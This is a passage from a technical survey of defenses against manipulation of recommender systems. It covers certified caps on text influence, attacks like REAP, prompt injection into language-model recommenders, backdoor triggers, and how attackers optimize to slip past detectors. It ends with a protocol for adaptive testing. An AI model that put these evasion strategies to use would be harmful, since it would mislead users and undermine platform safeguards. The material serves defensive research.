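$$\begin{aligned}|s(u,i)-\langle h(u),\hat z_i\rangle| &= \gamma\,w\,|\langle h(u),r(C_i)\rangle|\\ &\le \gamma\,\|h(u)\|\,\|r(C_i)\|\le\gamma.\end{aligned}$$

The proof uses only the lengths of the vectors and the range of the gate, so it holds even if a creator fools the encoder and the gate. It shows that a score can differ by at most γ from the score based on frames alone. A single title edit can therefore move the score by up to 2γ, from γ below the frames-only score to γ above it.

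The cap covers a completely new title, an added paragraph or a false claim, which smoothing certificates, such as the one for web search from Liu and colleagues, do not. It also doesn't need an approved original text or a vote over altered copies. But the platform has to redesign its ranker and find trustworthy evidence, and the cap limits honest corrections to a title as strictly as dishonest edits.

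### From scores to ranks

A small change in score can still cause a large change in rank, because a large catalogue has many videos with nearly equal scores. Suppose one user's scores for 20,000 videos follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows how far three of these videos could rise if their claims added the full γ to their scores.

| Score from frames alone | Rank from frames alone | Best possible rank, γ = 0.02 | Best possible rank, γ = 0.1 |
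|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 10,000 | 8,415 | 3,173 |
| 0.10 | 3,173 | 2,301 | 455 |
| 0.19 | 574 | 357 | 37 |

Scores can range from −1 to 1, so an increase of 0.02 is only 1% of the range, but it moves the first video past 1,585 others. The third video passes only 217, but that takes it into the top 500, where users are more likely to see it.

Users see new and established videos in one list, but the platform scores the two groups with different models. Evidence-First Ranking keeps the ordinary ranker for established videos because a ranker that used only frames would rank them poorly, with an NDCG@10 of 0.0210 against 0.0475 for one that also uses covers and titles. Each model ranks the whole catalogue, and the merged list orders videos by their percentile in their own group's model. A new video in the top 1.5% of its model's ranking goes next to established videos in the top 1.5% of theirs.

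Merging by percentile keeps either group from filling the list just because its scores are higher. When Wang and colleagues merged by standardized scores instead, new videos filled 46% of the top ten places and NDCG@10 fell by 34%.

Using percentiles also extends the guarantee to the merged list. A new video's place in that list depends only on its rank in the frame-based model, and a higher score never worsens that rank. Its best possible place is therefore the one it would get if γ were added to its frame-based score. Averaging the possible rise in place over a group of users gives a certified limit on the attack's gain.

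### Results on MicroLens-100K

Wang and colleagues attacked the system with REAP, their search for the most effective edits to a video's cover and title. Recall@100 is the share of new videos that reached the right user's top 100.

| System | Average gain from REAP, points | Certified limit, points | Target-group users with the video in their top 500 | NDCG@10 | Recall@100, new videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
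| No defense | 29.2 | None | 1.6% → 12.8% | 0.0469 | 0.1133 |
| Frames only (γ = 0) | 0 | 0 | Unchanged | 0.0454 | 0.1637 |
| γ = 0.02 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 3.3% → 5.0% | 0.0451 | 0.1699 |
| γ = 0.05 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 2.9% → 6.1% | 0.0452 | 0.1684 |
| γ = 0.1 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 3.0% → 9.2% | 0.0458 | 0.1556 |
| γ = 0.2 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 2.4% → 9.6% | 0.0465 | 0.1408 |

At γ = 0.02, NDCG@10 for established videos fell by 4%, while Recall@100 for new ones rose by 50%. The certified limit was 1.4 times the gain that REAP achieved, so no attack on covers and titles could do much better than REAP. The gap is partly because the limit is calculated from the worst possible claims for each user separately, whereas a creator has to show everyone the same cover and title.

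The researchers fixed the cap γ at 0.1 before seeing any results, but the best results come from a different value. At γ = 0.1, the certified limit of 27.7 points is almost as large as the undefended gain, so a platform would need a much smaller γ for a useful guarantee.

It might even set γ to zero, which uses frames alone. Raising γ from there to 0.02 increased Recall@100 by only 0.006 and slightly lowered NDCG@10, while giving attackers 5.4 points. Titles can add information missing from the frames, such as the video's language, but most of the improvement for new videos came from ignoring the packaging.

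Robust training can work as well as Evidence-First Ranking against the measured attack. On the hybrid ranker, which has learned vectors for established videos, the attack still gained 5.4 points under Evidence-First Ranking, and NDCG@10 was 0.0506. Both results were slightly worse than with strategic training. But Evidence-First Ranking found more of the new videos, with a Recall@100 of 0.171 against 0.128, and its limit on the influence of item text also holds for edits that REAP never tried.

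### A dataset where frames were no better

The second dataset, ShortVideo, is much smaller, with 3,687 users and 8,779 videos. With the encoder used in the table above, a cap of 0.02 cut REAP's gain from 31.6 points to 5.0. Recall@100 for new videos hardly changed, from 0.0352 without a defense to 0.0351. With the CLIP encoder, this recall fell 16%, from 0.0294 to 0.0247.

UAT-MC, the adversarial-training method by Xian and colleagues, found more new videos than the undefended ranker with both encoders, but attackers still gained 14.9 and 20.6 points. A platform with similar data would have to choose between accuracy for new videos and a guarantee.

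The cap follows from the formula, so it protects the ranking on any dataset, but frames are good evidence only for some videos. Where the footage is uninformative, as in static slideshows, Wang and colleagues suggest a larger γ, which would also give sellers more influence.

### A cap for established items

Evidence-First Ranking does not cap the influence of packaging on how established videos are ranked. A similar proof does cover items that already have interactions. *Federated Semantic Residuals for Multimodal Recommendation* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2026) starts with a recommender that identifies items only by number and learns from interactions. Its method, SERA, adds a correction based on text and images, and limits the size of that correction to *R*ᵤ for each user.

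An item outside the top *K* can enter it after the correction only by overtaking an item inside. The correction can raise or lower each score by at most *R*ᵤ, so the two items' original scores differed by at most 2*R*ᵤ. If the tenth item scores 2.0 and *R*ᵤ is 0.3, only items that already score at least 1.4 can enter the top ten, whatever their text contains.

Li and colleagues designed SERA for accuracy and did not test it against an attack. They chose its settings by accuracy on held-out data, for three recommenders on six datasets. In 9 of the 18 cases, the best setting used the largest of the ten correction budgets they tried. In half of the cases, the resulting 2*R*ᵤ is more than 12 standard deviations of the user's interaction-based scores, so text could lift almost any item into the list. A platform that chooses a cap for accuracy alone may get a valid proof that rules out very little.

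### Choosing the cap when sellers respond

A large cap does well on held-out data partly because sellers wrote the item text before the new ranking rule gave them a reason to change it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives an economic model of this problem. A website has a true relevance η and a gaming ability *a*, but a search engine sees only *x* = η + *m*β*a*, where β is the weight it gives to *x* and *m* measures how easy *x* is to manipulate. A larger weight leads to more manipulation, which makes *x* less informative.

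For a simple case, let *m* be 1 and let η and *a* be uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error is then (1 − β)² + β⁴. A designer who ignores manipulation sets β to 1 and gets an error of 1, the same as if they had ignored *x*. A designer who keeps refitting β to new data settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best β is 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

The best weight, 0.59, is hard to maintain because the new data collected under it seem to justify raising it to 0.74. Frankel and Kartik therefore argue that the designer should commit to using the data less than will later seem justified. The same reasoning suggests that a platform should set γ below the value that looks best in testing and avoid raising it when titles become more honest. The experiments on short videos do not measure this effect, because REAP uses the same amount of search at every value of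 γ.

### Evidence in shops, bookstores and job sites

No published study appears to have tested Evidence-First Ranking on products, books or jobs, so the substitutes for video frames in the next table are suggestions by analogy. Good evidence has to be hard for the seller to change and still predict what users want.

| Service | Seller's claims | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
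| Shop | Title and description | Verified specifications, return rates, independent reviews | New products have no returns or reviews |
| Bookstore | Blurb and keywords | The text of the book, a librarian's subject headings | Language models make new text cheap to write |
| Job site | Job posting | Verified employer and pay, how long past hires stayed | Small employers have few past hires |

For a new product, verified specifications may be the only evidence available. They can show that a boot is waterproof and comes in size 42, but not whether it is comfortable or attractive. A ranker that relied on them might recommend new products poorly, as the frame-based ranker did on ShortVideo.

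Reviews contain more of this information, but sellers can fake them. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected 131,459 reviews from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. Only about 20% of the sampled text concerned specific product attributes, and much of the rest was general praise. Their defense, Sieve, uses a language model to extract claims about attributes and merge those with the same meaning. Sieve records only whether a claim occurs, so repeating the claim has no further effect.

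The researchers then added false claims about attributes to the reviews of the lowest-ranked product. The table shows how many places the product rose when GPT-5.5 did the ranking.

| Share of reviews altered | No defense | Sieve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 places | 10 places |
| 60% | 28 places | 13 places |
| 100% | 40 places | 14 places |

Sieve removed most of the benefit of repeating a claim but not the benefit of lying, because it does not check whether claims are true. It also discards the number of honest reviews that make the same point, which is useful information. A laptop with one battery complaint gets the same record on that point as a laptop with 500. Counting only reviews from verified purchases would preserve these numbers and require a purchase for each false claim, though a seller can pay people to buy.

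### Recommenders that read everything in one prompt

The proofs work because item text enters the score through a separate term with a known maximum. Most language-model recommenders have no such term, because any word in the prompt can affect how the model processes all the others. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token.

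Experiments can measure the influence of particular sentences, but they cannot set an upper limit for all sentences. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had language models choose between two similar products, one of which had an added sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts." They raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The strongest wording they tested offset a price difference of 21.4%, or $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones, but a seller might find wording that offsets more.

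Capping the model's attention, which sets how much weight each part of the input gets, may not be enough to prove a useful bound either. Wang and colleagues built a ranker in which a video's title could only change the weights of its frames within fixed limits and add a small, capped correction. REAP gained 13 to 15 points against this ranker, but the proved bound was 46 to 50. None of the 25 settings they tried lowered the bound below 36.9. A useful bound would be even harder to prove for a general language model, which has many layers of attention and no comparable cap.

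A platform could redesign the recommender instead. One model run would score an item from verified information alone, and a second would read the seller's text. Ordinary code would then limit the second result to between −γ and γ and add it to the first. David C also recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model. Each run would have to contain only one candidate, because otherwise one seller's text could change another item's score. The titles in the user's history would also have to come from a trusted source, at least in the first run. This design would need two runs per candidate, and nobody appears to have tested how much accuracy it would lose.

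Redesigning models has already produced a guarantee against a different kind of manipulation, in which attackers try different orders of the candidates in a prompt. In *Ranked by Position* (2026), attackers with 50 attempts on Amazon book data gained exposure with all four sizes of an ordinary language model, but gained none with models whose design makes the order irrelevant.

### Why the training data must be clean

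A cap limits how far text can move a score from its starting point, but it doesn't ensure that the starting point is right. In Evidence-First Ranking, the network that scores frames learns from users' interactions with established videos. Fake users could teach it that a certain visual style appeals to gaming fans. Every new video in that style would then get a high score before its title had any effect, and the proof would still be correct.

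In SERA, the starting score comes directly from interactions, so fake histories like those in AlignPoison could raise it without changing the capped text correction. Text can also affect the starting score during training, so Li and colleagues block the text correction from influencing how the interaction-based model learns. When they removed this block as a test, the cap no longer covered everything the model had learned from text.

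Even with honest users, the protection for new videos is temporary. Once a video has enough interactions, the platform treats it as established and ranks it partly by its packaging, with no cap on the packaging's influence. A misleading title can help a video reach that point by attracting clicks, which then become training data for the next version of the recommender.

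## Tests against attackers who know the defense

When a shop rejects a listing, the seller can change the text and submit it again. In most experiments on defenses, researchers run an attack, apply the defense and record the result without letting the attacker adapt. When researchers retested published defenses for image classifiers and language models, using attacks designed for each defense, they often found that most of the reported protection disappeared. Few defenses for recommenders have been tested this way.

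### What the attacker knows

Attackers in these tests fall into four groups, depending on what they know about the defense:

- A fixed attack is one that the researchers built or trained the defense to stop.
- An unseen attack played no part in building the defense, but nobody designed it to get past the defense either.
- A querying attacker submits edits to the defended system, sees how it responds and tries again.
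- A fully informed attacker knows how the defense works, including its rules and thresholds, and plans around it.

Many published attacks query the recommender but not the defense. For example, TextSimu uses feedback from the recommender, but in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, Wang and colleagues applied RewriteDetection only to texts that TextSimu had already produced. Yang and colleagues likewise did not show GuardAgent's verdicts to any attacker.

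An attacker who cannot query a system can sometimes build a copy of it. Wang and colleagues tested this in the short-video study *Beyond Covers and Titles* using REAP, a method that searches for effective cover and title edits. REAP gained 32.0 percentile points when it could query an undefended ranker. It gained 24.0 points when the edits were chosen on a substitute ranker, so hiding the real ranker's scores removed only a quarter of the gain.

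Detailed knowledge of a model does not always help an attacker, though. In the same study, an attacker who knew the model's weights altered individual pixels of the cover. The altered videos reached the top 500 for 91.5% of targeted users, but for only 0.6% after simulated compression, resizing and cropping. Visible captions remained much more effective after that processing.

### The most promotion that escapes detection

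An adaptive attacker facing a detector wants the listing that gains the most exposure without triggering an alarm:

$$\max_{x'\in A(x)} G(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x')<\tau.$$

Here *x* is the original listing, *A*(*x*) is the set of versions the seller could submit, *G* is the exposure a version gains, *D* is the detector's suspicion score, and τ is the threshold above which the detector flags a listing.

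Suppose a seller has three drafts that would gain 30, 18 and 12 places, with suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 catches the first two, and the seller gains 12 places with the third. If the first and third drafts swapped suspicion scores, the detector would still catch two of the three (67%), but the seller would gain 30 places. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would block all three drafts but also flag more honest listings.

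Some defenses change the ranking instead of flagging text. These defenses give the attacker no threshold to stay under, so the attacker looks for the edit that gains the most in the defended system. REAP does this.

Studies of attacks often limit how far the text may change, but that limit is only a stand-in for a real detector. Zhao and colleagues, for example, compare a beauty product's original title with its rewritten one and require that at least 70% of all the distinct words in the two titles appear in both. In their own example, a title for an eyebrow pencil, fewer than half do, probably because their method keeps its best attempt when it runs out of rounds. A detector might flag such a title, or it might pass one that changes much more.

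### The hardest test each defense has faced

The table lists the most demanding reported test of each defense.

| Defense | Hardest reported test | Type of attacker |
|---|---|---|
| RewriteDetection | TextSimu, the attack it was built to detect | Fixed |
| P-Scanner | Backdoor triggers chosen before the test | Fixed |
| RETURN | CheatAgent's insertions into user histories | Fixed |
| *RoLLMRec* (Shehmir and Kashef, 2026) | Prompt injection at a 10% level | Fixed, as far as described |
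| LoRec | Three kinds of fake user absent from its labeled examples | Unseen |
| SemanticShield | Two kinds of fake user absent from its training | Unseen |
| GuardAgent | DrunkAgent, absent from its training | Unseen |
| One history filter and two text cleaners | *VENOMREC* | Unseen |
| AMR, UAT-MC and strategic training | REAP, with 200 queries per target | Querying |
| Evidence-First Ranking | REAP's edits plus replaced footage | Knows the defense |
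| Smoothing and voting methods | Proof for a limited number of edits or fake users | Any, within the limit |

The triggers in P-Scanner's final test did not change in response to the scanner, so it does not belong lower in the table. P-Scanner does train against a second language model that writes triggers the scanner misses, but that model is part of the defense. Training against it improved the scanner. With the word "Ethereal" at the end of artists' names, the attack succeeded 84% of the time when the scanner had trained only on random triggers and 52% after the full training. An outside attacker could search for triggers that the finished scanner misses, but the tests did not include such a search.

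In tests by Zhang and colleagues, LoRec did well against kinds of fake users that were not in its labeled examples, and SemanticShield did well in a similar test. Li and colleagues chose reinforcement learning for SemanticShield partly because they expected it to generalize better than ordinary fine-tuning on labeled examples. None of the attackers in these tests tried to avoid either filter. Ning and colleagues likewise tested RETURN by repairing histories that CheatAgent had already altered.

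The filters tested in *VENOMREC* failed against an attack that was not designed to evade them. On clothing data, the attack put a target item in the top 20 for 71.70% of users without a defense and 71.74% with the history filter. The filter checked only users' behavior, while the attack also changed the item's text and image. One of the text cleaners slightly reduced top-20 exposure but raised the share of users with the target in their top five from 11.6% to 14.8%. Only defenses that pass this kind of test need a harder one, in which the attacker knows the defense.

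The REAP experiments are the only ones in the table in which an attacker repeatedly queried the defended system. Against the undefended ranker, the attacker gained 26.2 points by trying 120 random combinations of edits, and 80 refining queries raised the gain to 29.2. Against strategic training, the gains were 13.7 and 16.4 points. Most of the gain came from the first 120 attempts, but a different kind of search might find more.

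REAP also had exact scores for its sample of users, which a real creator could rarely get. Those scores make the test harder for the defense, but REAP could choose only from a fixed set of edits, which makes the test easier.

### Ten attempts at passing a detector

GuardAgent missed 12% of manipulated titles on Amazon data and 32% on Yelp data. If *m* is the share that a detector misses and each attempt has an independent chance of passing, at least one of *n* attempts passes with probability

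$$1-(1-m)^n.$$

The table gives this probability for both datasets, along with the chance that an honest seller gets at least one false alarm in the same number of edits.

| Number of submissions | Amazon, manipulated text passes | Amazon, honest seller flagged | Yelp, manipulated text passes | Yelp, honest seller flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 3% | 32% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 9% | 69% | 3% |
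| 10 | 72% | 26% | 98% | 10% |

Real attempts are not independent. Yang and colleagues turned off random variation in their language models, so the same title should get the same verdict each time. Titles that differ by one word will often get the same verdict too.

The miss rate is also an average over easy and difficult items. A detector that misses half of all attempts for one-fifth of items and 2.5% of attempts for the rest still misses 12% overall. Ten attempts per item would then succeed for nearly all of the difficult items but only 22% of the others, or 38% in total, compared with 72% if every item had the same 12% miss rate. If the detector missed every attempt for 12% of items and caught every attempt for the others, ten attempts would do no better than one.

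These calculations assume the seller learns nothing from a rejection. A seller who does learn could have more than a 72% chance of passing within ten attempts. GuardAgent's explanations help honest sellers correct their listings, but dishonest sellers can also use them to learn what to change. A platform could give reviewers the full explanation and sellers a more general one, though honest sellers would then find their mistakes harder to fix.

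A version of the seller's text that gets past the detector may gain less exposure than the rejected versions would have, or none at all. A test should therefore record both whether the detector accepts the text and how much exposure the accepted text gains.

A platform can hinder attackers without improving the detector if it limits submissions. If attempts are independent, allowing three submissions instead of ten cuts the chance of success on Amazon from 72% to 32%. An attacker would need 8.3 attempts on average, so accepting one edit a week would make the average wait about eight weeks. The delay would also apply to honest sellers who need to correct a size or a safety warning, so a platform might exempt corrections that a reviewer can check quickly.

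Penalties make each attempt costly. If a seller earns *B* from an accepted manipulation and loses *L* from a rejection, an attempt is profitable on average only if

$$mB>(1-m)L.$$

At a 12% miss rate, any penalty above 14% of the expected profit makes an attempt unprofitable on average. At a 32% miss rate, the penalty has to exceed 47%. These figures assume that passing the detector brings the full profit, so smaller penalties would be enough if accepted versions usually gained little.

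Honest sellers would sometimes be penalized too. Suppose a shop suspends sellers after their second flag, and assume that GuardAgent's Amazon rates hold and its verdicts are independent. A manipulator would have a 23% chance of getting a listing through before suspension, and an honest seller who made ten edits would have a 3.5% chance of being suspended. The risk would be much higher for honest sellers whose usual writing resembles manipulation, because they would be falsely flagged repeatedly. Human review before any suspension would protect them. The platform would also need to apply its limits to verified businesses rather than to accounts, which are easy to replace.

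### Replacing part of the video

Wang and colleagues tested Evidence-First Ranking, which scores a new video mainly from its frames, against an attacker who knew this. They kept REAP's best cover and title and replaced part of the video with footage from a video popular with the target group. Replacing 5% of the running time gained 3.4 percentile points, and replacing half gained 23.9.

It is unclear whether the figures of 3.4 and 23.9 points include the effect of the cover and title. In the main test, REAP gained 5.4 points under the tightest cap without changing any footage, more than the 3.4 points reported here. The two figures may therefore measure only the effect of the footage, or they may come from a different sample of videos.

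Relying on frames makes a ranker more sensitive to changes in the footage. In a separate test, an attacker who replaced half of the video gained 23.6 points against a ranker that used only frames and 9.8 against the undefended ranker, which also read the cover and title. An attacker who can no longer gain much from a misleading cover therefore has more reason to change the video itself, although this takes more work.

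The researchers varied the amount of footage but do not describe searching for the most effective clip. A fully informed attacker might gain more than 23.9 points by choosing the clip more carefully.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on what viewers get. If a cook replaces half of a cooking video with gaming footage, the result is half about games, and a ranker should show it to more gaming fans. Strategic training explicitly rewards such changes. Wang and colleagues agree and treat copied footage as a separate problem of tracing its source. A platform could look for copies by comparing new frames with frames from existing videos.

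The case is harder when the added footage lasts only a few seconds. A three-second clip is 5% of a one-minute video, and a gaming fan who gets a cooking video because of such a clip has good reason to feel misled. Under Evidence-First Ranking, the clip contributes only 5% of the average that the ranker scores. The study's other design let titles change the weights of frames, so a title could give the clip up to 28% of the weight under the tighter of two limits and up to 74% under the looser one. A seller could then use a misleading title to increase the effect of a small change to the footage.

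Viewers' reactions would help distinguish real improvement from manipulation. If gaming fans watched the altered video to the end, the recommendation would have been a good one. The experiment could not measure these reactions because it used existing data, and no user had seen the altered videos.

### Defenses in layers

A platform can combine several defenses so that one catches what another misses. In *RoLLMRec*, Shehmir and Kashef propose a layered recommender that filters instructions hidden in the input, retrieves facts to check the model's answers, uses trust scores in the ranking, and feeds audit results back into the system. The design also covers images, but the experiments did not test this part.

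Under a prompt-injection attack at a 10% level, the system's "robust hit rate" for the top ten stayed above 0.63. This presumably measures how often users still get the right item, so it can stay high even if many users also see the attacker's item. In ordinary use, the system's NDCG@10 was up to 6% higher than that of three other recommenders. Those three learn from interactions and do not read prompts, so comparing the system with them doesn't show how well it resists prompt injection. A better test would be to switch off the layers one at a time and attack the remaining system.

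Layers of defense are much less effective if they share a weakness. Suppose two detectors each miss 12% of manipulated listings. If their mistakes are independent, only 1.4% of these listings get past both. Now suppose that one-fifth of the manipulated listings are fluent rewrites, and that each detector misses half of these and 2.5% of the others. Each detector still misses 12% overall, but 5% of the listings get past both, even if the detectors' mistakes are independent within each group. A seller who submits only fluent rewrites gets 25% of them past both detectors, or 50% if the detectors use the same language model and make exactly the same mistakes.

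The second detector also causes false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 3% of honest listings, the two together wrongly flag between 3% and 6%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

A recommender that reads both text and images has a partial check against manipulation, because an altered title may conflict with an unaltered picture. *VENOMREC* found that this check worked less well when the attacker coordinated changes to both. Fake histories combined with separate edits to the text and image put the target in the top 20 for 56% of users, and coordinating the edits raised the share to 72%.

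Attackers can also combine methods that different layers of a defense are meant to stop. In a test on beauty products, TextSimu's listings appeared in the top 50 for 7.4% of users in the most vulnerable recommender. Adding fake users who chose random items raised that share to 9.9%. A platform that tests its listing check and its history filter separately would not measure this combined effect.

Layered defenses should therefore fail for different reasons. A listing check works well in front of Evidence-First Ranking because the cap on text does not depend on the check. With the tightest cap, a seller who completely evades the check can gain at most 7.5 points on average by changing the cover and title. Two language models that both judge whether a listing sounds natural do not provide this fallback.

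### Evidence from live platforms

The experiments in the table used existing datasets, and none took place on a live platform. Wang and colleagues came closest by simulating how a video service processes uploads, using comments as a substitute for views.

Platforms publish figures on the fake reviews and accounts they remove. These figures show that manipulation is common, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how much the platforms missed. Removals could rise because the detector has improved or because fraud has increased.

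Offline tests may exaggerate the threat by giving attackers exact scores that a real platform would hide. They may also understate it, because real sellers have months to experiment, can watch which competitors succeed, and may pay specialists who work for many clients.

A platform could collect better evidence by introducing a defense in some randomly chosen product categories but not others. Reviewers who do not know which categories have the defense could then check a random sample of listings from both groups for manipulation. The difference in exposure of manipulated listings between the groups would estimate the defense's effect. The comparison should run for several months because the effect may shrink as sellers adapt. Sellers who work in several categories could still apply what they learn in one category to another.

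### A test protocol

The following protocol would test a listing check together with a language-model recommender. Before the test, the platform should decide what counts as success. For example, it might accept an average gain of at most five percentile points after 100 attempts, false alarms on at most 1% of honest edits, and a loss of at most 2% in NDCG@10.

1. Choose 300 rarely recommended products at random and fix all settings of the defense. People who did not build the defense should carry out the attack.
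2. Repeat the attack with different levels of knowledge. One attacker gets no access to the system, another builds a copy from public data, another sees verdicts and rankings, and the last gets the prompts, weights and thresholds. Only random choices made while the system runs stay secret.
3. Give each attacker 1, 10, 100 and then 1,000 submissions per product, and count rejected drafts as submissions. Report the largest gain among accepted versions at each budget, including the share of users who see the product in their top 5, 20 and 50. If the gain is still rising at 1,000, the test has not found the attacker's limit. Run the test both with and without the platform's delays and penalties.
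4. Ask honest sellers to edit about 4,200 other listings. They should correct errors, add missing details and rewrite descriptions, some by hand and some with current AI tools. This sample is large enough to measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within about 0.3 percentage points. Record how much exposure honest edits lose, even when the defense does not flag them.
5. Fine-tune the recommender again on data that include the altered listings and the clicks they attracted, and let the platform update its defense. Then give the attackers a new budget. Three rounds would show whether the defense keeps up. In a separate run, add fake users equal to 0.1% of real ones, so that the defense faces altered text and false histories together.
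6. Measure the hit ratio and NDCG@10 without an attack, both with and without the defense. Report the results separately for cold-start items, established items and users with unusual tastes, and include the added computing cost and delay per recommendation.
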